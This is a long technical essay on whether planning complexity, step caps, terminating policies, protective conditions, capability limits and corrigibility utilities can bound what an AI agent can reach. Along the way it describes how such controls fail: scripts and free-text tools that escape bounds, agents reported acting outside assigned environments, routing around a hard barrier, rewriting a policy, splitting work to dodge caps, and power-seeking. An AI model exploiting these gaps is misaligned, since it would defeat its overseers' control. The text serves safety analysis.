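Suppose first that the assistant has only the move, label and send tools. It can move any file directly to any folder and change any label directly, and the model records which templates the assistant has sent to whom. The assistant can reach about 4 × 10⁴⁷ states, but a shortest plan moves each file, changes each label and sends each message at most once, so it has at most 20 + 20 + 80 = 120 actions.

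The run tool makes this bound useless. Limiting scripts to 1,000 ordinary keyboard characters wouldn't help much, since the number of possible scripts would still have 1,978 digits. More importantly, a script can contain loops, create files and write other scripts. With unlimited memory, it can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can always tell whether some call to the tool leads to a bad state. A real computer has finite memory, which makes the problem decidable in principle. But one gigabyte holds eight billion bits, which gives a bound of 2 to the power of eight billion, far too large to help in practice.

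If scripts can also move files and send messages, removing the other tools would shorten the tool list but barely reduce what the agent can do.

Less obvious tools can cause the same problem if their parameters are free text. A tool that writes files under any name lets the agent create unlimited new objects. If another program later runs one of those files, writing it amounts to running a script. A tool that sends free text to a colleague or another agent lets the agent cause whatever the recipient may do in response. The send tool in the table is safer because it offers only ten templates, but the model should still include any action a template is likely to prompt.

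To restore the bound, the designer could replace run(script) with a list of approved scripts. Ten scripts that each take one of the 20 files as a parameter would add 200 ground actions. If the scripts only move files, change labels and send templates in ways the agent already could, they are macros, so shortest plans still have at most 120 actions. If one of them downloads a file and runs it, the bound no longer holds.

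The bound also depends on who else uses the files. If a colleague puts a file back after the agent has moved it, the agent has to move it again, and the total can exceed 120. A tool that sometimes fails has the same effect.

A tool list also records only what the designer meant to permit. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026 and an Anthropic disclosure of 30 July 2026 both reported that the companies' agents had acted outside their assigned environments. A bound computed from the assigned environment doesn't cover such actions. The analysis should therefore list everything the agent's accounts, network connections and software actually allow, including actions the designer never expects the agent to take.

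## Worst-case hardness and what capable agents solve

Bylander began his 1994 paper by arguing that no intelligent creature has time for intractable computations, so a theory that requires them can't explain how intelligent creatures think. Robots presumably don't have the time either, so such a theory can't guarantee anything about how well they will perform. He therefore looked for planning problems in which every instance is easy, and found few. He accepted that a heuristic method, which solves most instances quickly but not all, is valid when partial or approximate solutions are good enough, but he left such methods aside. A capable agent is likely to use these methods, so a proof that its planning problem is PSPACE-complete is weak evidence that it will fail.

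### The case that hardness confines any agent

Some writers see hardness as a source of safety. Pebblebed's *“Intelligence” is not a technical term. Hardness is*, a post on an investor's blog, takes this view. Complexity results hold for every algorithm, so the author expects hard problems to limit a superintelligence just as they limit people. The author also suggests deliberately using hard problems as obstacles for AI, as cryptographers do when they design ciphers.

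Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* describes and rejects a longer version of the argument. According to this version, most tasks that matter to an agent are NP-hard or worse, so any agent can solve only small instances. A better agent would solve slightly larger ones and benefit slightly more, and the long-term consequences would also be small.

Branwen's main example comes from the writer Ramez Naam, who applied the argument to AI systems that design their successors. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, a system twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design one only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. That successor would be about 70% as intelligent as its designer, so progress would stop.

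### What a worst-case result covers

A problem is intractable if every algorithm for it is slow on some inputs. These inputs may be rare, and they may differ between algorithms. Only an infinite family of tasks can be intractable in this sense. If a single task has a plan with 90 actions, a program that just prints those actions solves it very quickly, even if nobody knows which program that is.

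Real inputs can be much easier than the worst case. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities, known as the travelling salesman problem, is NP-hard, but *Complexity no Bar to AI* reports an optimal solution for 85,900 cities. Planners that translate their tasks into SAT can likewise solve formulas with millions of variables and clauses.

An agent can also accept an answer slightly worse than the best one. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. Branwen notes that closing the last fraction of a percentage point can take an enormous amount of computation.

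For some problems, even a good approximation is hard to guarantee. Tan and Grastien studied the problem of achieving as many goals as possible. They found that if actions have no preconditions and up to four effects, no polynomial-time algorithm can always achieve more than 94/95 of the maximum, unless P = NP. The same limit holds if actions have one effect and up to three preconditions, all positive. The theorem doesn't rule out a polynomial-time algorithm that always comes within about 1% of the maximum, though even that shortfall could matter if, for example, the goals are files to delete.

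In *Inapproximability of Optimal Multi-Agent Pathfinding Problems* (2025), the same two researchers prove limits of this kind for routing several agents through a network. The aim is either to minimise the makespan (roughly, the time until every agent arrives) or to get as many agents as possible to their goals.

Sometimes an agent can change the problem. A warehouse robot may navigate worse than a person, but this hardly matters once someone puts barcode tags on the floor. Rewording the problem is not always enough, though, since Bäckström and Jonsson proved that no polynomial reformulation turns plan existence for STRIPS into a problem in NP unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. A SAT-based planner avoids this obstacle only by limiting the length of the plans it considers.

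That theorem applies to methods that must work for every task, and few agents need such a method. If an agent can reach a bad state in a hundred ways and ninety-nine of them involve a hard puzzle, it can still get there by the one that doesn't.

If a search takes 2ⁿ steps for n facts, a computer that is a million times faster can handle only about 20 more facts in the same time. Naam's premise that a better agent solves only slightly larger instances is correct for a problem like this. Branwen replies that a small advantage on one task can still have large consequences. This matters especially for a safety claim, because the faster computer would let an agent that could handle only 50 facts open the valve, which requires handling 60.

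Branwen also quotes Scott Aaronson, who points out that to defeat humanity, machines would only need imperfect heuristics that are better than ours, not a fast way to solve every NP problem.

A forum post, *10 quick takes about AGI*, goes further and claims that complexity theory is of no practical use for judging the limits of AI. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Complexity no bar to AI* argues more moderately that complexity is a decent guide to difficulty, especially if we look at the average case and allow approximate answers. This seems right, and some limits are firmer. The switch row's minimum of 2ⁿ − 1 flips is a property of that particular task, so it applies to every agent and doesn't depend on any conjecture.

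### Easy tasks in hard domains

Brafman and Domshlak remark that many planning systems succeed even though planning is PSPACE-complete. They cite Bylander's explanation that people analyse each domain and write algorithms to suit it. A domain here is a fixed set of action schemas and all the tasks that use it.

Malte Helmert's *Complexity Results for Standard Benchmark Domains in Planning* (2003) examines the domains used in planning competitions. In many of them, finding some plan takes polynomial time, but finding a shortest plan is NP-hard. In Logistics, for example, an agent can easily deliver parcels one at a time, but combining trips to shorten the plan is hard. The blocks world follows the same pattern.

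Other domains are hard even when the plan doesn't have to be optimal. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes through a maze to marked positions, and one push can leave a box permanently stuck. Deciding whether a solution exists is PSPACE-complete.

Requiring a shortest plan can make even a trivial task take a lot of computation. Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* that a search can take exponential time even with an almost perfect estimate of how far each state is from the goal (a heuristic).

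Suppose an agent must turn on 20 switches, in any order, so the shortest plan has 20 actions. Suppose also that the heuristic underestimates the remaining distance by one in every state except the goal. Every other state then appears to lie on a 19-action plan, and A*, the standard algorithm for finding shortest plans, has to examine all 1,048,575 of these states to rule out such a plan. An agent that doesn't need to prove its plan is the shortest can turn on the switches without this search.

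### Lower bounds on running time

Bäckström and Jonsson's *Time and Space Bounds for Planning* gives explicit bounds on how slow the worst cases are, which NP-hardness alone does not establish. It shows that none of the NP-hard cases in Bylander's classification, or in the one for SAS+, can be solved in time subexponential in the number of variables. All but one of the proofs assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and the other assumes a similar conjecture about covering a set.

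A stronger version of the hypothesis implies a tighter bound, that no algorithm can solve every planning problem with one-effect actions in substantially fewer than 2ᵛ steps, where v is the number of two-valued variables. Bäckström and Jonsson describe an algorithm that nearly achieves this bound for most natural classes of problems, even when it must find a minimum-cost plan.

These lower bounds depend on unproved hypotheses. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, so is its stronger version. That would not by itself produce a faster planner, but we could no longer cite the bounds as evidence that none exists.

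One of the results depends on the difficulty of a different problem, graph colouring. If each action has at most one precondition, which must be positive, an algorithm that found shortest plans in far fewer than 2^(v/2) steps, where v is the number of facts, would also colour graphs faster than any method known when the paper appeared. With 100 facts, 2^(v/2) is about 10¹⁵ steps.

The paper also shows that PSPACE-complete problems don't necessarily take longer to solve than NP-complete ones. It cites two constructed classes of planning problems, one NP-complete and the other PSPACE-complete, that have the same upper bound on running time and, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the same lower bound. The difference between NP and PSPACE concerns memory and short proofs, and it need not affect how long an agent has to search.

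### Width and the search IW(k)

Width is meant to measure how hard an individual task is. Nir Lipovetzky and Hector Geffner introduced it in 2012 along with IW(k), a breadth-first search that keeps a state only if it is the first to make some combination of at most k facts true. A task with 100 facts may have 2¹⁰⁰ states, but IW(1) keeps about 100 of them and IW(2) about 5,000. The search takes polynomial time for any fixed k, although IW(6) may have to keep 1.3 billion states.

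If a task has width k, the search algorithm IW(k) finds a shortest plan. *Computing Planning Width* (Song, Umboh and colleagues, 2026) compares the definition of width to crossing a river on stepping stones. Each stone is a combination of facts, and adding a single action to any shortest plan for reaching one stone must give a shortest plan for reaching the next. The width is the number of facts in the largest stone, on the route that keeps this number as small as possible.

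In one example, block A is on B, B is on C, and the goal is to have C on A. The agent puts A on the table, takes B off C, and then picks up C. "Holding C" alone is not a usable stepping stone, because the agent may have put B on A, which leaves no room for C. The search has to track two facts together, that the agent is holding C and that nothing is on A.

In the blocks world, Logistics and sliding-tile puzzles, every task with a single goal fact has width at most two. This matters for safety because people often describe a bad state with a single fact. If such a task has small width, an agent can quickly find a shortest plan for it, even though planning in general is PSPACE-complete.

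A task can have a large width and still be easy. Turning on twenty switches that can each be flipped independently has width 20, even though turning on any one of them has width 1. IW(1) discards every state with two switches on, because each of those switches has already been on in some earlier state. Width-based planners avoid this by pursuing one goal at a time.

The row of twenty switches has a width of at least six, because the plan passes through 1,048,576 states and the definition requires a different combination of facts for each one. If "on" and "off" are separate facts, twenty switches have only 583,569 combinations of up to five facts that can be true together.

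### Certifying a small width

Calculating a task's width in advance would be useful, but it can be as hard as planning. Song and colleagues prove that deciding whether a task has width at most k is PSPACE-complete when k is part of the input. The problem is PSPACE-hard because a task with n facts has width at most n if it has a plan and infinite width if it has none, so a method for computing width would also determine whether a plan exists.

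If k is fixed, the question is coNP-complete, which means it is as hard as showing that a 3SAT formula has no solution. The proof uses a task in which two routes lead to the same k facts after the same number of actions. The first route is always open and also provides an extra fact that the agent needs for the last action. The second route doesn't provide that fact and is open only if the formula has a solution. If the formula has no solution, the k facts are enough to identify the first route. Otherwise the search must track the extra fact as well.

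*Planning Width Is Hard to Approximate Even Given the Unique Optimal Plan* shows that a task's width is hard to estimate even roughly. It is NP-hard to distinguish a width of 1 from a width proportional to the number of facts, even when the only shortest plan is given.

The construction again has two routes. On the first, the agent keeps all m tags and gains a fact M. On the second, it assigns values to a formula's variables and gives up one tag. It gains M at the same point as on the first route only if those values satisfy the formula. If the formula has no solution, M alone identifies the shortest plan, so the width is 1. If the formula has a solution, the agent can also arrive with M and any one tag missing. In that case, only M and all m tags together identify the shortest plan, so the width is m + 1.

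Yet these tasks are easy to solve, because the second route also leads to the goal and takes only one more action than the first. We therefore can't judge how hard a task is to solve from how hard its width is to compute. An agent also doesn't need to know the width, since it can run IW(1), IW(2) and so on until one of them finds a plan.

### Language models as planners

For several years, studies found that language models could not plan reliably. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) report in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* that this is no longer true of the best models. They created 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, to reduce the risk that models had seen the answers in training. The blocks-world tasks had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in an earlier, widely used set of tasks.

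The models received each task as a formal description and had to write out the whole plan without tools. A separate program checked every plan, and any valid plan counted, however long. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each task. To find out how much the models relied on the meanings of words, the researchers also ran every task with all names replaced by random strings.

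The table shows how many tasks two of the models solved, compared with Scorpion Maidu, a classical planner that won one of the competition's tracks. Renaming makes no difference to the planner.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names | GPT-5 | GPT-5, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
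| Floortile | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| Total (360) | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks and GPT-4.1 solved 20, so most of the improvement within this family came with GPT-5, which OpenAI trained specifically for reasoning.

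Complexity classes do not predict these results well. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete in general, but both models solved a third of the tasks. In Miconic, a lift carries passengers between floors, and an agent can easily find a plan by carrying them one at a time. Scorpion Maidu solved all 45 of these tasks, but Gemini 3.1 Pro missed nine. Plan length may be part of the reason, since the longest valid plan from any model was GPT-5's 1,729-step solution to a Miconic task.

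Some knowledge from training may have helped even with random names. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure. It never recognised the other four domains, yet it solved only seven fewer tasks in them when the names were randomised.

Planning with a language model takes much more hardware than classical planning. DeepSeek-R1, another model in the study, needs over 1,000 GiB of GPU memory, while the classical planners ran on a single processor core and often took only seconds. Corrêa and colleagues also note that classical planners are still decisively better at finding shortest plans.

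In a later paper, *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) assume that language models plan poorly and ask why. In their blocks-world experiment, replacing the names of all the predicates reduced a model's success rate from 67.5% to 40.0%, although the tasks and their shortest plans stayed the same. This drop is larger than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, which suggests that the effect depends heavily on the model.

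They also tested ways to predict the length of a task's shortest plan. The best was an old heuristic that ignores everything an action makes false and adds up the estimated number of actions for each goal. Its estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.93 with the actual lengths, where 1 is perfect, but the test counted only tasks that a breadth-first search could solve within 12 actions. For the row of twenty switches, the heuristic estimates 20 actions instead of 1,048,575, because the agent could turn on each switch in order if nothing ever became false. So a low estimate doesn't prove that an agent can reach a bad state soon.

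Language models can also use other programs to search for a plan. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026), a model translates a task from ordinary language into a formal description, and a classical planner then looks for the plan. In all three domains tested, this worked better than asking a model for the plan directly. An agent with access to a planner may therefore solve tasks that its language model could not solve alone.

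Drexler and colleagues instead had a language model write rules for a given domain that determine which choices a search tries. With these rules, the search solved 1,709 of 1,890 test tasks, more than each of three established planners, and mostly within a second. Because the rules always lead to plans of polynomial length, no set of them can cover every Tower of Hanoi task, and none can cover every Sokoban task unless NP = PSPACE. They can still solve many individual Sokoban tasks.

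### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models on four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. The models had to write out every move for a simulator to check. They did well on the Tower of Hanoi with few discs, but their accuracy fell to zero as the number of discs grew. Near that point, they also began to write less reasoning instead of more. Giving them the solution algorithm made little difference. Many readers took the results as evidence that such models do not really reason.

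*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a comment credited to the model Claude Opus and Alex Lawsen, disputed what the test measured, arguing that the longest solutions could not fit within the models' output limits. It also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. When asked instead for a program that prints the moves, models gave correct answers for 15 discs.

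The objection about output limits is right for large puzzles but doesn't explain all the failures. Fifteen discs take 32,767 moves, which at ten tokens a move (a token is a short piece of text) would be over 300,000 tokens, far above the limit of 64,000. But the models were already failing at around ten discs, which take 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens.

A simpler explanation is that small errors add up. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has a 90% chance of completing 100 moves correctly, but only a 36% chance of completing 1,023. For 20 discs, it would need an error rate of about one in a million per move for a 35% chance.

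*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that completed the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzle without a mistake. The researchers split the puzzle into 1,048,575 separate steps. For each step, they gave a small language model the current position and a rule for choosing the next move, then repeated the question until one answer led the others by a set number of votes. They threw out answers that were too long or badly formatted.

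Voting works because the error rate falls quickly as the required lead grows. Suppose each answer is right 99% of the time, errors are independent and, in the worst case, all wrong answers agree. If the winning answer must be three votes ahead, a wrong answer wins about once in 970,000 steps, which gives a 34% chance of finishing the puzzle. Requiring a lead of four votes raises that chance to 99%.

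The Tower of Hanoi takes no search once someone knows the rule, so these results don't measure the difficulty of planning. They show that a model makes mistakes over long sequences and that a system can correct them. For safety claims, this means that a plan with a million actions isn't out of reach just because a single model would make a mistake somewhere along the way. However, people gave the million-step system its rule, so its success is no evidence that an agent would discover such a plan unaided.

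### Building barriers from hard problems

The proposal to constrain AI with hard problems relies on a comparison with cryptography. But a good cipher needs almost every key to be hard to find, while NP-hardness guarantees only that some instances of a problem are hard. Much of today's encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and factoring isn't known to be NP-hard. People trust that it is difficult because many experts have tried for decades to factor the kind of numbers these systems use.

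A good cipher is only one part of a secure system. Branwen describes how the US National Security Agency intercepted computers in the mail, exploited software bugs and obtained keys through legal orders, none of which required solving the mathematical problem behind the cipher. Likewise, if the tool that opens a valve requires the solution to a large 3SAT formula, an agent might find another tool that controls the valve.

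If we know only that an agent's planning problem is PSPACE-complete, we can't guarantee that the agent will carry out every task its actions allow, assuming P ≠ PSPACE. We also can't guarantee that it will fail at a particular task, such as opening a valve. To support a claim that it will fail, we would have to show that this particular task is hard.

Hardness can also be a bigger obstacle for the person checking an agent than for the agent. The agent needs only one plan that opens the valve, and a heuristic that usually works may be enough to find it. To show that the valve will stay closed, the checker has to rule out every such plan, so a heuristic that usually works is not enough. A designer who can choose the agent's available actions therefore has good reason to choose a set that makes planning easy, so that a program can determine whether any plan opens the valve.

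## Limiting plans and policies instead of actions

A designer can't always keep an agent's actions simple enough to make planning easy, because the agent may need more complex ones for its job. The designer can instead limit how the agent uses its actions, for example by capping the number of steps in a plan, fixing the rules for choosing each step, or requiring certain facts to stay true throughout the plan.

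### Caps on the number of steps

A counter that stops the agent after k actions limits everything the agent does, whereas a bound on the length of shortest plans still lets it take a longer route. If k is polynomial in the size of the task, deciding whether the agent can reach a bad state within k actions is in NP. Enforcing the cap takes almost no computation, but proving that no sequence within it does harm can still be hard. With 100 actions to choose from at each step and a cap of 50, there are 10¹⁰⁰ sequences of 50 actions.

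The cap only works if each step is small. In the switch row, switch 6 first comes on at flip 32 and switch 7 at flip 64, so an agent capped at 50 steps can't get past switch 6. If the agent can also run the macro M(20) as a single step, it can go much further. M(20) takes the first 20 switches from "all off" to "only switch 20 on", or back again, so the agent can use it as it used switch 1 before. It then turns on switch 25 at step 32, after 16,777,216 flips, with 18 steps left.

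The count must also carry over from one run to the next, because the switches stay where the agent left them. If switch 10 opens a valve, the valve opens at flip 512, in the eleventh run of 50 flips.

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, proposes caps of this kind as a basis for law. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Osogami objects that agents now gain much of their ability from computation during use, which is hard to measure. An agent can store the results of one search for use in another, and developers can retrain a model to do in one step what used to take a long search. Safety methods that check the state of the world are limited because nobody can observe the whole state of an open environment, whereas the agent's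 own actions are easier to record.

Under this proposal, developers would give a regulator the list of permitted actions, a limit on consecutive autonomous actions, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. At the limit, the agent would have to stop or continue under close human supervision. If several agents work together, the limit would apply to their combined actions, so they couldn't exceed it by passing work to one another.

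The limit would rise gradually. In the simplest version, sequences of T actions become acceptable once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk. This can fail in the switch row. If switch 6 opens the valve, every sequence of 31 flips is harmless, but the 32nd flip opens it. Good evidence about all shorter sequences is also hard to get, because with 100 actions to choose from at each step, there are 10²⁰ sequences of length ten.

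Osogami accepts that length is not a direct measure of risk and presents the cap as a baseline for further work. The proposal does not yet address agents that happen to cooperate without coordinating, and it relies on legal penalties against developers who evade the rules. It also lets developers decide which actions count. If they count tool calls but not every word a model generates, which seems sensible, a call that runs a script would count as one action, just like M(20).

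### Policies that must terminate

A designer can also fix the agent's policy, the rules for choosing an action in each situation. Drexler and colleagues study policies whose rules refer to features of the state, each of which is either a true-or-false value or a whole number. Each policy must pass a test for structural termination, which shows from the rules alone that no execution can go on forever.

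Their example has two rules, which we can read as instructions for a robot that clears parcels off a floor. One feature is whether the robot is holding a parcel, and the other is the number of parcels on the floor.

- If the robot is holding nothing and there are parcels on the floor, it picks one up. "Holding" becomes true and the number goes down.
- If the robot is holding a parcel, it puts the parcel on a shelf. "Holding" becomes false and the number stays the same.

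To go on forever, the robot would have to keep picking up parcels forever. Each pickup lowers the number of parcels on the floor, no rule raises it, and it can't fall below zero. With ten parcels, the robot stops after 20 steps. If the second rule let the robot put the parcel back on the floor, the policy would fail the test, because the robot could pick up and drop the same parcel forever.

In general, the test checks each loop in the rules for a step that changes some feature in one direction while nothing else in the loop changes it back. Such a step can't happen forever, so the test removes it and checks again, until no loops remain. The amount of computation depends on the number of features, not on the size of the task. Drexler and colleagues allowed up to 12 relevant features per loop in their experiments, which gives up to 4,096 combinations of "true or false" and "zero or more than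 zero".

The test guarantees more than an eventual stop. Suppose we summarise each moment of an execution by the stage the policy has reached (its mode) and the exact value of every feature. If the same summary occurred twice, every feature would have returned to its earlier value in between. But in any loop that passes the test, some feature changes in only one direction, so it can't return. No summary ever repeats, and an execution therefore has fewer steps than there are possible summaries:

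q(n) = M × 2ᵇ × p(n)ᶜ

M is the number of modes, b the number of true-or-false features, c the number of numerical features, and p(n) a limit on how many values a numerical feature can take in a task with n objects. The policy fixes M, b and c, and p(n) is a polynomial, so q(n) is one too. The robot has one mode, one true-or-false feature and one numerical feature that ranges from 0 to 10. This gives 22 summaries and a limit of 21 steps, and the robot takes 20.

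A polynomial bound can still be very large. For example, ten numerical features that can each take 100 values give at least 10²⁰ summaries. Finding the bound for a particular agent requires calculating q(n) for its task.

The same applies to the Tower of Hanoi. No terminating policy can solve it for every number of discs, because a tower with d discs needs 2ᵈ − 1 moves, which eventually exceeds any polynomial. If a policy's bound is n⁵ steps, where n is the number of objects, then a tower with 20 discs and three pegs has a bound of 23⁵, or about 6.4 million steps. The puzzle needs only 1,048,575 moves, so the theorem does not rule out the policy solving it. With 30 discs, the bound is about 39 million steps but the puzzle needs over a billion moves, so the policy cannot solve it.

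Some tasks also need search. In Sokoban, for example, no simple rule identifies every push that leaves a box stuck. Drexler and colleagues therefore add a "choose" rule, which marks a decision where only one option has to work. A search procedure tries the options in turn and goes back when one fails. Every path stays within the polynomial bound, but the number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of choices, so seven choices with seven options each give 823,543 combinations.

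The agent has to do this search in a model of the task. If it tried the options in the real world and undid the ones that failed, each attempt would be short, but the total number of actions could be exponential.

### The October 2026 experiments

Drexler and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write one policy for each domain, while a second agent running the same model looked for solvable tasks on which the policy failed. All the resulting policies passed the termination test. The researchers compared them with three domain-independent planners, LAMA, BFWS and Levitron, and gave each program 30 minutes and about 8 GB of memory per task. The table shows how many tasks each solved, with the domains grouped by whether the learned policy uses choose rules.

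| Domains | Test tasks | LAMA | BFWS | Levitron | Learned policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy needs no search | 1,500 | 1,034 | 867 | 1,117 | 1,486 |
| Policy uses choose rules | 390 | 234 | 247 | 281 | 223 |
| All | 1,890 | 1,268 | 1,114 | 1,398 | 1,709 |

The policies' lead comes entirely from domains where they never have to search. In the other domains, they solved fewer tasks than any of the planners. The comparison also favours the policies somewhat, because they were prepared for each domain in advance and the planners were not. The language model had access to the domain beforehand, including the program that generates its tasks, and the learning took up to 11 hours per domain.

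The policies generalised well. In all but two domains, training tasks had at most 65 objects, while test tasks had up to 19,615. Drexler and colleagues proved that each policy solves its training tasks, but it may fail on others. This matters little for a safety claim, because the proof of termination covers every task in the domain, whether or not the policy solves it.

The proof covers an agent only if the policy produces the agent's behaviour. It doesn't guarantee that a language model will stop if the model can ignore, rewrite or restart the terminating policy it wrote. The features must also change only as the rules specify. If people keep dropping parcels on the floor, the number of parcels there can rise even though no rule raises it, and the robot may never stop.

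### Conditions on the states along the way

An agent can do a lot of damage with a short plan. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, imagine a software agent that is told to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable files. They propose two kinds of condition that a planner should respect whatever its current goal.

The stricter one is "dont-disturb". For a condition C, such as "file f is on tape or still exists", it requires that

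if C holds for f in the initial state, then C holds for f after every action in the plan.

A dont-disturb condition protects only what was true at the start. The agent may delete a temporary file it created, and it need not recover files that somebody lost earlier. A plan with no actions therefore satisfies every dont-disturb condition, so these conditions can never contradict one another.

Their planner enforces the conditions while it builds a plan. Before it adds an action, it compares each of the action's effects with each condition and works out when the two would conflict. Deleting paper.tex, for example, violates the condition above if there is no copy on tape. The planner then has four options:

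- Disavow: do nothing special, if the effect was already true in the initial state.
- Confront: if the harmful effect occurs only in certain circumstances, make sure that they don't arise.
- Evade: add steps that keep the condition true, such as copying the file to tape first.
- Refuse: leave the action out and look for another way.

The file paper.tex exists at the start and deleting it always removes it, so the planner has only the last two options, which are to back up the file or leave it alone.

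Each comparison is fast, taking time proportional to the number of effects multiplied by the length of the condition. In this example, the result is the same as giving the delete action the precondition that a copy exists on tape. However, finding a plan that respects the conditions is still an ordinary planning problem and can be just as hard. Weld and Etzioni note that the planner may have to search much deeper for a safe plan, or may never halt.

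The weaker condition, "restore", applies only at the end of the plan, and the goal takes priority over it. For instance, an agent might have to decompress old mail files to search them, but should compress them again afterwards. The planner first finds a plan for the goal, then adds clean-up goals and drops any that it can't achieve. But if two actions would achieve the goal and only one does permanent damage, the planner may pick the harmful one and never reconsider. Weld and Etzioni didn't encounter this problem in the cases they examined, and they think this is partly because most actions in software and kitchens are reversible.

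Dont-disturb conditions bar a plan from entering any state in which a protected fact has become false. Restore conditions limit only the state in which the plan may end.

All this relies on the assumptions of classical planning. Weld and Etzioni also require each action's description to list everything the action changes. Without a complete list, Bylander's "finish" button would pass the planner's test.

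A condition also protects only what its author thought to mention. An agent forbidden to delete a file could free just as much disk space by emptying it, because the file would still exist. Weld and Etzioni point out that some goals inevitably use things up, as making an omelette uses eggs, and that finding the plan that uses the least may require looking at every plan. They also warn that an agent that also had to prevent people from harming themselves might turn down useful work and spend all its time watching for danger.

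### Finding a suitable change to the task

If some of an agent's plans break a condition, a designer will want to know what to change. *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* studies whether a planning task can be made to comply with a given condition on the sequence of states by making at most a given number of edits to the initial state, the goal or the actions' preconditions.

The paper considers two meanings of "comply". The weaker one requires at least one plan to satisfy the condition, while the stricter one requires that a plan exists and that every plan satisfies the condition. The stricter meaning is the one that matters for safety. Requiring a plan to exist rules out the trivial solution of stopping the agent from doing anything. In one example, a truck delivers meat and coffee and must always return to its depot afterwards. Adding "the truck is at the depot" to the goal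 is enough, because every plan must then end with the truck there.

For five of the six combinations of what to edit and what must comply, deciding whether a suitable change exists is PSPACE-complete, the same as deciding whether a plan exists. For edits to the initial state, for example, an algorithm can try each possible initial state in turn, reusing the same memory. For edits to the goal, it must remove every goal state that bad plans reach, and it can count these states without storing them.

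The exception is making every plan comply by editing preconditions, which is probably the case that matters most to a designer who restricts an agent's actions. There may be exponentially many edits, and the paper's algorithm must store them while it checks that no noncompliant plan remains. The paper's only upper bound for this problem is NEXP^NP, a class between NEXPTIME and EXPSPACE. Nobody has shown that the problem is that hard.

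The number of edits is also a poor measure of how simple a change is. Each edit to a precondition permits or forbids an action in one state. Suppose a model has 20 facts and an action with no preconditions. Adding the rule "only when the power is off" takes one line, but it forbids the action in half of the 1,048,576 states, so it counts as 524,288 edits.

A positive answer about "all plans" covers only plans that reach the stated goal and visit no state twice. An agent that pursues a different goal, or revisits a state on the way to this one, may still break the condition.

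### Limiting an agent's powers

Some safety proposals would limit the agent itself, without analysing its plans. Yudkowsky (2017) argues in *Limited AGI*, an Alignment Forum wiki entry, that an AI built for a task of limited scope may need only limited material and cognitive powers. On this view, it is better not to run a dangerous search than to run it and hope that it returns a safe answer.

Limiting an agent's material powers restricts its reach, while limiting its cognitive powers mainly restricts how much it can search. Yudkowsky lists two obstacles to limiting an agent's powers. The first is that more power helps with almost any goal, so an agent will tend to seek it unless its designers prevent this everywhere it could arise. The second is that specific abilities come from a general architecture. A general AI would not have separate modules for thinking about cars and planes, so nobody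 could simply weaken one of them.

A bounded AI would work under similar limits in a single domain. It would be capable enough in that domain to be useful, too weak in other respects to cause a catastrophe, and easy to interrupt. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, fits this description fairly well. The main objection is that in some domains, such as medical research and software for critical systems, the useful abilities are hard to separate from the dangerous ones. Critics also doubt that limiting some systems would help much if other developers built stronger ones.

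In either case, a limit on cognitive powers has to cover the whole system, including any planner that a language model can call. A limit on material powers still works if the model calls a planner, because a better plan is no use without the actions to carry it out.

### Corrigibility and short horizons

An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction and lets people shut it down. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to guarantee this through the agent's preferences instead of its actions. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five terms:

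α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅

The terms, from highest to lowest weight, reward waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible changes, and doing the task. The gaps between the weights are large enough that no gain on the task can make up for a loss of safety. This works only because the task reward has an upper limit.

Nayebi proves that, in a single round, an agent with exactly these preferences always asks before it acts, leaves the switch alone and tells the truth. This guarantee resembles a cap of one autonomous action, since a person has to approve every step. It limits the agent's reach only indirectly, through the agent's choice among permitted actions.

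Over several rounds, the theorem allows for small errors in what the agent has learned and in how well it plans. It limits the probability that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible. The limit is proportional to the size of the errors, multiplied by

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹

where T is the number of rounds and γ, the discount factor, says how much the next round matters to the agent compared with the present one.

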